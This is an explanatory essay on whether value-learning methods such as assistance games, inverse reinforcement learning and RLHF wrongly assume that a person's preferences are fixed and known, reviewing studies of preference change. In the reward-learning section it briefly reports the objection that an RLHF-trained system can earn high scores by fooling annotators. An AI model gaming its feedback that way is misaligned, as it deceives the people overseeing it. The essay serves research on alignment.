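# Changing Human Preferences as a Problem for Value Learning

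## The fixed and known reward in assistance games and reward learning

Value learning is the part of AI research that studies how a machine can find out what a person wants and act on it. The literature calls the machine "the robot", even when it is only software, and calls the person "the human". Writing down everything the human wants has proved very hard, so researchers have worked on methods by which the robot infers it from what she does, such as how she performs a task, which of two results she picks, or when she reaches for the off switch. Most of these methods assume that she has a single set of preferences, that it stays the same for as long as the robot deals with her, and that she knows what it is. Some researchers, including a few who built the methods, have objected that people's wants change over time and that people often find out what they like only by trying it.

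### Reward functions and how to infer them

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of someone making a series of choices. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action. It also has a reward function $R$, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, standing for how much the human values it. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. To choose well, she needs the value of each action, which counts the reward now and everything that follows if she goes on choosing well:

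$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Filling a kettle earns nothing in itself, but it has a high $Q$ if tea comes after it.

Planning starts from a reward function and works out behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way: it starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Two difficulties show up at once. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and nobody behaves perfectly. Most researchers deal with the second by assuming noisy optimality, which means that the human chooses the best action most often and makes errors that do not depend on her past experience. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the version that most Bayesian methods use to Ramachandran and Amir. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality,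 and in it the probability of an action grows exponentially with the action's value:

$$P(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here θ is the reward parameter, which determines the human's reward function and which the robot does not observe. β measures how reliably the human chooses the best action. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to picking the best action every time. In between, she makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, which seems about right for people.

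With this formula in hand the robot can run Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each θ and multiplies in the probability of every choice it sees:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$$

Every factor in that product contains the same θ, with no date on it.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in relying on IRL to make a robot helpful. The first is that a robot that watched someone's mornings and adopted her reward function would end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising *her* reward. The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes she performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her will instead explain the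 steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try.

Their remedy was a game for two players who share the human's reward, although only she observes θ. It is known as the assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The definition has these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players see.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
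- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of the next state given the present state and both actions.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters, which the definition describes as "static" and "only observed by" the human.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the single reward function by which both players score.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know.
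- γ, the discount factor.

Play begins with one draw from $P_0$, which sets both the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players observe the current state and act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. $T$ then produces the next state.

The fixed-reward assumption is that the human's reward function does not change during the interaction. θ is drawn only once, and the transition rule changes $s$ but not θ, so no event in the game can alter her preferences. The known-reward assumption is that she knows her reward function and acts on it, perhaps with random error. She sees θ before her first move, so nothing that happens afterwards can teach her anything about it.

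A toy example from the same paper shows how much depends on the human's knowledge of her own preferences. She makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of both. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the items she makes herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she chose this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one of each is her best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. But she can teach the robot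 this way only if she can tell 0.49 from 0.44 in her own preferences.

The two assumptions also keep the mathematics manageable. Planning for two players who each hold private information is very hard in general. In this game the only private information is θ, which the human observes once. That let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a partially observed MDP (POMDP), a problem for a single planner who cannot see part of the state. The hidden state consists of a world state and a value of θ, and an optimal robot can choose actions based only on the current world state and its belief about θ. If the human were still learning about θ, the robot would also need a belief about what she believes.

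Later work on assistance games has mostly kept both assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the game up to house-building in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each episode draws one house from a dataset and shows it only to the human. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158. In Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a robot infers preferences from the condition in which people have left their surroundings, and it too maximises a reward that only the human knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) still has a human who knows the goal and a robot that has to infer it.

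### Reward learning

In reward learning, the designer first estimates a reward function from human behaviour or feedback, and the robot then optimises that estimate. The human is a source of data rather than a player. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a dominant way of training AI assistants, follows this pattern. Annotators say which of two responses they prefer, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and training pushes the system towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

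Laidlaw and colleagues object that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets a system earn a high score by fooling the annotators. They add that the system has little reason to ask clarifying questions, since it is trained to produce a single well-rated response. In an assistance game, the robot's score depends on the human's reward parameters θ rather than on anyone's feedback, and asking a question can raise its score later. The two approaches give the robot different incentives, but both model the human as having a fixed reward that the human knows.

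That is easiest to see in the general formula of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$, together with a rule ψ that translates each option into something the robot might do. For a comparison, the options are the two courses of action on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the courses she could have shown. For the off switch there are two, pressing it and leaving it alone. Pressing it translates into "what the robot had done so far, followed by nothing", and leaving it alone translates into whatever the robot was about to do. So a press tells the robot that, for her, stopping beats carrying on. When ψ gives a single course of action for each option, the probability that she picks option $c^*$ is

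$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

and the robot multiplies its belief about the reward function $r$ by this number each time feedback comes in. Both assumptions are there. The $r$ carries no time index, so Monday's comparison and next year's are evidence about the same thing. And the $r$ in the exponent is her actual reward, so whatever she chooses, she chooses by the standard that the robot is trying to learn.

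The formula leaves room for error, and Jeon and colleagues give a decent reason for its form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places the formula in a line of choice models going back to psychology in the 1920s, in which every option has a hidden utility that the person perceives with some noise. I don't think the noise in the standard formula covers people who are unsure what they want, because it is independent from one choice to the next and its typical size is fixed, while someone who has never tried the alternative will keep making the same error until she tries it.

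### Two assumptions, four combinations

The assumptions that the reward is fixed and that the human knows it are independent, and researchers have dropped them one at a time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), θ can change from round to round, but the human observes the new value before she acts. Nature must fix the whole sequence of values before play starts, so the robot can't alter it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), θ is drawn once and stays fixed, but the human has to learn about it from the rewards she experiences.

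| | She knows her present reward | She is still finding it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Her reward stays fixed** | The original assistance game; the Minecraft houses | A newcomer who would always prefer coffee but has never tasted it; the model of Chan and colleagues |
| **Her reward changes** | A tea drinker who wakes up wanting coffee and knows it; the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Someone whose taste shifts while she is still trying things |

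Which assumption is less plausible depends on what θ represents. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell offered two readings. In the first, θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a description of what we would want the system to do overall. It could well be static, but it is no longer reasonable to assume that the human observes it at the start. In the second, θ is closer to how she feels from day to day. She may know that well enough, and her behaviour may follow it closely, but it certainly isn't static. Anyone who wants to keep both assumptions therefore has to find a case where θ is static and the human knows it from the start.

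Another way to keep the reward fixed is to treat what changes as part of the state of the world. If a person wants tea on cold days and coffee on warm ones, her reward function can stay the same and depend on the weather. Moods could be handled the same way if the robot could observe them. But in the original game both players observe the state, so a mood hidden from the robot can't be part of it, and the definition doesn't include any other hidden quantity that can change.

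### Ten teas and ten coffees

Suppose a woman pours her own drink every morning and a robot makes her one every evening. The robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers tea or coffee, and it assumes that she picks her favourite 90% of the time. (In the Boltzmann formula, this means β is about 2.2 if the reward gap between the two drinks is 1.) A tea lover is nine times as likely as a coffee lover to pour tea, so each tea she pours multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by nine. After ten teas, the odds are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

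Now her taste changes, and she pours coffee. Each coffee divides the robot's odds on tea by nine. After nine coffees the robot still gives tea a 90% chance, and the tenth brings it back to even odds. By then she has had nine evenings of unwanted tea, and the tenth evening's drink is a coin toss. If she also slips back to tea one morning in ten, as the robot's model allows, reaching even odds takes twelve and a half mornings on average. After a hundred teas, it would take a hundred coffees to reach even odds, even without slips.

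This happens because the same θ appears in every factor of the product, not because of the 90% figure. At 60%, each cup would move the odds less in either direction, so it would still take ten coffees to offset ten teas. Multiplication ignores order, so ten teas followed by ten coffees leave the robot with the same belief as twenty cups alternating between the two. The robot can only conclude that she is a tea lover who chose coffee by mistake ten times in a row, or a coffee lover who chose tea by mistake ten times in a row before that. Its model doesn't include the possibility that she changed her mind.

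The result is very different if the robot allows a 1% chance each day that her taste has flipped. The odds that she prefers tea then level off at about 790 to 1, however many teas she pours, and two coffees are enough to bring them back to roughly even.

The known-reward assumption can fail even if her tastes never change. Perhaps she poured ten teas because she grew up with tea and has never tried coffee, which she would love. The robot's odds of 3.5 billion to 1 in favor of tea are then wrong from the start, and waiting for her to pour ten coffees won't help, because she may never try coffee at all.

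### The critique

Chan and colleagues objected in 2019 that applications of preference learning, from news feeds to human-robot interaction, assume people act noisily optimally on stationary preferences, when in practice they often don't. In their example, a person is trying out different desk arrangements to see what works. A robot that assumes each choice shows what she likes will infer the wrong preferences and miss the chance to show her an arrangement she would never have tried.

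Two of the people behind this criticism, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had worked on the original assistance game, and work on the new paper began in 2017, only a year after that game appeared. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that sees someone choose tea or coffee. In the original game, the robot then knows what to make her next time. Drawing that conclusion would be a bad mistake with a child, or with a visitor from a society that has neither drink, because they have to try things before the robot can infer much about their goals from their choices.

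The 2019 paper somewhat conflates the assumption that a person's reward is fixed with the assumption that she knows it. Its stated objection is to the assumption of stationary preferences, but its main example is people who are still learning what they prefer. The robot sees a person's choices drift whether her reward is changing or she is still learning it. But a learner's underlying reward may never have changed, and the paper's own model treats it as fixed.

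Alignment researchers have circulated another version of the objection as an imagined conversation. An AI asks a woman what she really wants, and she says money. It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If she knows her reward function, that more or less settles the question, and the AI starts making money. With the numbers from the kitchen example, two candidate goals and answers that are right 90% of the time, her two answers put the odds at 81 to 1 in favor of money. But the second answer counts as new evidence only if her errors are independent. If she said money because she had only ever pictured ordinary life, where money lets her buy things without losing friends, she will say it again however often the AI asks.

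The alternative is to suppose that the person has several partial pictures of the world, each with clear preferences for familiar situations, and that her "true" reward is the result of reconciling them. An AI built on that view has a reason to keep asking questions after she says she wants money, such as whether she would still want it if she could buy nothing with it and everyone despised her. The reconciling may fail, and nobody has a settled account of how to do it. The difference between the two views hardly matters for everyday tasks, but it matters a great deal for a system with the power to pursue her answer to the extreme.

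*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and questions whether the human has a true reward function at all. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them against each other. If he was right, the function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist, and uncertainty about which function she has is misplaced. This claim is bigger than the other two and harder to build on. It would count equally against models in which her reward drifts or she learns it, because those also assign every outcome a number.

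### The assumption as a useful simplification

When the host of AXRP asked how realistic it is that the human observes θ at the start, Hadfield-Menell replied that the model is, like all models, "wrong but perhaps useful". He describes CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider family and says that the real situation adds several people, rewards that change, and partial information everywhere. In his thesis, he says that CIRL formalises help for a "fully informed" principal with a "static utility function". The assumption is explicit, and the dispute is over what one can safely conclude from a model that contains it.

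Part of the defence of assuming that the human knows θ is that it makes the game easier to solve. The planner doesn't have to track any uncertainty on her side, so Hadfield-Menell could work out her best reply to each robot plan directly, without searching through every rule she might follow. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this cut the time to find the best robot policy from 394.5 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took about 0.16 seconds. These games are tiny, but a version with a human who is learning would be even harder to solve, and researchers could hardly have started there.

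A better argument, to my mind, concerns bad news.

 A human who knows her reward function could always act as if she didn't, so a team can never do worse, at its best, because she knows more. It follows that if some robot fails even a fully informed human, it will fail the rest of us too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac supply a case. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and the robot reads her moves as IRL does, as those of an expert working alone. At a certain point her shape allows only a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. A side block therefore has probability 1 if she wants her shape and ½ if she wants the other. If the robot gave her shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, its belief after the side block is

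$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

which stays below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. So a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will build the wrong shape, and no move open to her can stop it. She knows exactly what she wants and it makes no difference.

Positive results do not carry over in the same way. The paperclip maker's lesson depended on her knowing θ to within a few hundredths. A proof that a robot learns what someone like her wants gives us little reason to think a robot can help a person who does not yet know what they want.

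The assumptions are also close to true for some jobs. A player building one Minecraft house from a plan knows the goal, because the experimenters gave it to her, and it will not change before she finishes. The assumptions fit less well when a household robot keeps one running estimate of the same woman's preferences for ten years. Under a fixed θ, each consistent year makes the estimate firmer, so she will need more mornings to correct it if her preferences change.

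## Evidence that people's preferences change and are learned

A robot that keeps one estimate of a person's preferences for ten years goes wrong only if those preferences change or the person did not know them to begin with. Chan and colleagues treat both as common experience and cite four sources. They cite the French economist Maurice Allais and a textbook by the psychologist Jonathan Baron for the claim that preferences change with experience and time. They cite a theoretical chapter by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot and a set of auction experiments for the claim that people learn their preferences while expressing them. None of the four is a study that followed the same people long enough to observe changes in their preferences.

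Baron's *Thinking and Deciding* (2000) surveys research on judgement and choice. Chan and colleagues cite the whole book without naming a chapter, so the citation is more a pointer to the field than a piece of evidence. Allais's work does provide evidence, but not that people's preferences change or are learned.

### Two questions in Paris

Allais's case rests on two choices between gambles. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original sums, in millions of French francs. In one question a person chooses between

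- 100 for certain, and
- a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the other she chooses between

- an 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, and
- a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain 100 in one question and the chance of 500 in the other. Either choice is sensible alone, but together they contradict expected utility theory, in which a person attaches a utility $u$ to each sum and picks the gamble with the higher average. Taking the certain 100 means that

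$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Taking the 10% chance of 500 means that

$$0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0) < 0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to the same line with the sign turned round. No utilities satisfy both.

Allais put the questions to participants at a conference in Paris in 1952. According to the economist Bertrand Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), most of them gave the contradictory pair of answers, and so did Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders. Savage later reconsidered, reversed one of his answers and said he had corrected an error, but Allais didn't think there was an error. Mongin shows that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not as a description of how people's tastes work.

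The paradox concerns inconsistency, since nobody's preferences had time to change between the two questions and nobody received any money from which to learn. It is consistent with both the fixed-reward and the known-reward assumptions, but it is evidence against the idea that people's errors are random. In both questions, the difference between the two options' expected utilities is $0.11\,u(100) - 0.10\,u(500) - 0.01\,u(0)$. Under Boltzmann rationality, then, someone who takes the certain 100 with probability $p$ must also take the 11% chance of 100 with probability $p$. She gives Allais's pair of answers with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter, and she gives the opposite contradictory pair just as often. But most of the people in Paris gave the same contradictory pair, which noise around expected utility can't produce. Giving extra weight to certainty can explain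 their answers, and a person's reward for each sum of money doesn't have to change.

### Learning one's taste by consuming

Cyert and DeGroot published their idea in 1975 and came back to it in a book twelve years later. Decision theory, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out, allows a person to revise her probabilities when she gets new information but makes no provision for revising her utilities. Their remedy was to treat her own utility function as one more thing she is uncertain about. In the notation of the assistance game, her utility for an option $r$ depends on a parameter θ that she does not know, so she values the option by its average over her beliefs:

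$$U(r) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, u(r \mid \theta)$$

Then she consumes it and compares the enjoyment with what she had expected. The comparison gives her a signal $x$, which may be as crude as "better than I thought", and she updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid x) \propto P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The person's choices change because her beliefs $P(\theta)$ about her own preferences change, while the preferences θ stay fixed. In an assistance game, the robot has beliefs about θ in the same form. Here the person has them too.

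When people learn what they like by trying things, it can make sense for them to choose something they expect to like less. Suppose tea is worth 6 to a woman every morning. She has never tasted coffee, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it would be worth 10 to her and a 70% chance that it would be worth 2, which averages 4.4. If she has only one morning left, she should have tea, but with three mornings left she should start with coffee. She expects to lose 1.6 on the first morning, but afterwards she can have whichever drink she likes better. On average, that is worth 1.2 more per morning than tea alone, or 2.4 over the remaining two mornings. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early purchases of this kind as an investment whose return is information.

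If a robot assumes that a person knows her own reward, it will wrongly take her first cup of coffee as evidence that she prefers coffee to tea, when she expected to enjoy the coffee less. There is a 70% chance that she will go back to tea the next day, and the robot will then have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake, although neither was.

The model has its own problem, because a utility function has no natural scale. If she turns out to love coffee, the model gives coffee a utility of 10 and tea 6. Utilities of 8 and 6 would describe the same ranking of drinks, and of gambles on drinks, but they change the average. The first cup now lowers her expected utility by 2.2, each later morning raises it by only 0.6, and she needs five mornings for the experiment to be worthwhile. To average over possible tastes, she has to say how much being a coffee lover with coffee is worth compared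 with being a tea lover with tea, and no choice between drinks reveals this. A robot that averages over possible values of θ has the same problem.

Cyert and DeGroot's chapter offers little evidence that preferences change or are learned, because it is theoretical. They do cite the Allais paradox as the sort of inconsistency that a fixed utility function can't accommodate. But learning could explain Allais's results only if people discovered something about their taste for money merely by hearing a question about it, which seems implausible.

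*Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* (Shogren, List and Hayes, 2000) tested two explanations for the very high premiums people pay for new food products in laboratory auctions. One was that the novelty of being in an experiment raised bids. The other was that the novelty of the food did, because people were bidding partly to learn how it fitted in with what they already liked. Subjects bid in four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat, which range from very familiar to barely known. If the novelty of the experiment raised bids, the effect should fade similarly for all three goods. If people were paying to learn, the premium should appear for the unfamiliar food and shrink as they got to know it. The results favoured the learning explanation.

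This is evidence against the known-reward assumption but not against the fixed-reward assumption, since bidders who pay to discover a taste may have had that taste all along. It also shows how much a bid can differ from a reward. The woman with three mornings left would pay up to 0.8 to have coffee instead of tea on the first morning, although she expects to enjoy the coffee 1.6 less. However, repeated auctions can also teach people things other than their tastes. Bidders who see earlier prices may move their bids towards the market price without learning anything about what they like.

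### Discovered or constructed

The auction results fit the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996. On this view, people have coherent preferences, but their choices reveal them only after practice with real stakes and feedback. Early choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and full of anomalies, and later ones are more stable. If Plott is right, the known-reward assumption is false at first and becomes roughly true with experience. A robot could wait for a person to gain experience, or give more weight to what an experienced person does.

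In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) produced the best-known evidence on the other side. They showed business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a box of chocolates and some wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Although the digits were meaningless, students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with about $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Their *relative* valuations were still sensible, since nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one.

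A student who has never bought a cordless keyboard might just lack experience, so the same researchers tested something people could sample in full. They played an unpleasant noise through headphones, then asked one group of listeners whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Next, they asked both groups for the smallest payment they would accept to hear further bursts of different lengths. Although everyone had already heard the noise, the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. Both groups asked for more money for longer bursts, and the gap between them did not close as the trials went on.

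This is a different kind of failure from the one in the auctions. The tea drinker has a taste for coffee that she could discover, but if Ariely and colleagues are right, the listeners had no price for the noise until someone asked for one, and then stuck to it. In that case, they had no existing preference for the known-reward assumption to be right or wrong about. Their errors also weren't random. One arbitrary number pushed every later answer in the same direction, so a robot that averaged a hundred of those answers would become very confident in a figure that came from the experimenters.

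The size of the effect is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried similar procedures with everyday goods and gambles and found much weaker anchoring. Plott's hypothesis probably holds for goods that people consume often and can judge quickly. It seems less likely to hold for things people do once or twice in a lifetime, because they don't get enough practice.

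### Choosing changes later preferences

In the cases so far, a person's underlying taste may have stayed fixed, or may not have existed at all. Psychologists have studied change more directly in a long line of experiments. In the usual design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is that a close decision is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by coming to like what they picked.

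Chen and Risen (2010) objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise and the choice gives further information about what the person liked from the beginning. Suppose someone rates two paintings at 5 each, but her real liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She picks the one she really prefers, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally. The chosen painting has a real value of 6 in three of the four equally likely cases and 4 in the other, which averages 5.5. The rejected painting averages 4.5. If her second ratings are right on average, they will put the paintings a whole point apart on average, even though her liking for both has not changed.

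A fixed and known reward plus random error is enough to explain the classic result, and half a century of studies had not ruled it out. Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the options twice before choosing. Any spread in that group must come from the imprecision of the ratings, so only the extra spread among people who choose after the first rating and before the second counts as change. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) avoided the problem by asking people to choose between holiday destinations that they believed were being flashed on a screen too briefly to see. No destinations were shown, so existing preferences could not have guided the choice. Afterwards, people still gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had picked.

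*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled more than forty studies that controlled for the artefact and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. In another experiment, Sharot and colleagues (2012) found that people who had chosen between holidays still showed the shift in their ratings two and a half to three years later, but only for choices they had made themselves.

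This is the laboratory evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the assumption that a person's reward is fixed. It isn't decisive, because a person may instead infer from her own choice that she must have liked the thing, which changes her belief about her reward rather than the reward itself. Either way, her answers depend on what she chose before, so her errors are not independent. This matters for any method that learns from comparisons, because each time a robot asks someone to pick between two nearly equal options, it nudges her towards the one she picks, and her next answer will seem to confirm the first.

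### Kidney decisions, asked again and again

Most of these experiments last about an hour and concern chocolate, posters or holidays. Researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon studied how people answer the same serious question on different days. They chose kidney allocation because some researchers have proposed that AI tools should learn the public's moral views on it, and such tools normally learn from a single survey.

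Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran an earlier, smaller version of this experiment. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients who differed in factors such as years of life to be gained, dependents and time on the waiting list, and chose which patient should get the only kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

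On easy pairs, where more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, people hardly ever changed their answers. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they gave their own most frequent answer 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs. The inconsistency does not seem to come from carelessness, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

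Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%, so by this measure people resembled themselves across sessions only slightly more than they resembled strangers. Some disagreement is inevitable because sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a judge who always applied one strict rule, and found that her session models agreed about 88% of the time.

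They read the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that participants changed their way of deciding from one session to the next. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the simulated judge never makes a mistake, and a person with constant values who sometimes slips would also fall below 88%. Boltzmann rationality can also explain the wavering on close calls. It predicts that people will switch most when the two options are nearly equal in value, so a woman who picks one patient 86% of the time could have a fixed reward. A simulated judge with fixed weights and realistic slips would have been a better baseline.

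### The larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took about 22 minutes each. The patients now differed in eight respects, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers designed these six to range in difficulty, from seven of the eight facts favouring one patient (the easiest) to four favouring each (the hardest).

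People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the harder pairs. Because the usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often, this rate can't exceed 50%. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 34% over the six showings in three sessions, and about 38% over the ten showings in five. The 20% rate is therefore more than half of what random choice would produce.

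This figure alone is not evidence against either assumption, because it includes answers that changed within a single 22-minute session, and hardly anyone revises their values in that time. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes can't be mere noise, because they were associated with more difficult pairs, slower answers and the use of more facts. But noisy optimality predicts the link with difficulty, as it did in the earlier study.

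Their evidence on timing is more telling. They fitted a model to each person's 60 answers in each session, had two sessions' models judge 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the share on which they agreed for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the gap between the sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive, but the coefficient and the plot are negative.) If a person's reward were fixed and known, and her errors equally common in every session, the length of the gap would make no difference. With this many participants, chance is unlikely to explain this, but the relation is weak, and the length of the gap accounts for between 1 and 2% of the variation in rank. Tiredness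 could also explain some of the decline, since sessions that are far apart always include a late one, when people may be answering less carefully.

An average over 404 people can hide a few who change a great deal. Keswani and colleagues therefore divided the participants into four groups, splitting them at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and on how well their session models agreed.

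| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and leaned more and more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, from a more complicated start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most facts of all, and changed their relative importance a great deal |

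The researchers measured the complexity of a person's rule by its entropy, which is 0 if she decides on a single fact and about 2.08 if she gives all eight equal weight. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers. Errors that don't depend on past experience would not produce this trend. These people may have been working out what mattered to them, having not fully known their reward at the beginning. They may instead have come to care less about the minor facts, in which case the reward itself changed. Or they may have got bored and taken shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide to their preferences.

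For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation, 0.74, between the session number and the total shift in the importance of the different facts. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the total adds up squared changes from one session to the next and so can only rise. It would rise even for someone with constant values if the model estimated their weights imprecisely. The total rose more in this group than in the others, which does provide some information. These people also answered faster than the 55 who had stable models but unstable answers, so part of their instability may be due to haste.

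Participants who finished all five sessions also described how they had decided. Those with the most stable answers gave descriptions that matched their choices least well, saying they had considered more facts than their answers show them using. This suggests that asking people to explain their choices will not straightforwardly clarify what those choices leave unclear. It doesn't contradict the known-reward assumption, which requires only that a person act on her reward, not that she be able to describe it.

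Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of model separately on each person's answers and a third, a small language model, on everyone's answers together. With every method, error was higher for the 153 doubly unstable people than for the 147 doubly stable ones, by 5 percentage points for the language model and by 16 for one of the personal models. Random answering could explain most of this without any change in people's values. But the researchers also trained a personal model on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the doubly unstable group, its errors became more frequent as the questions went on. This trend was clear for three of the four sessions they trained on and marginal for the other. If the only problem were a constant level of random error, the model would have been equally inaccurate throughout. Together with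 the falling agreement between sessions, this is the best evidence in the study that these people's preferences, or their knowledge of them, were changing.

A robot's designer would want to know why a person's answers vary, because the remedies conflict. The robot should average all the answers if they are noisy, trust the recent ones if they are drifting, and trust the early ones if the person is tiring. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right for a given individual, and they recommend asking people for reasons as well.

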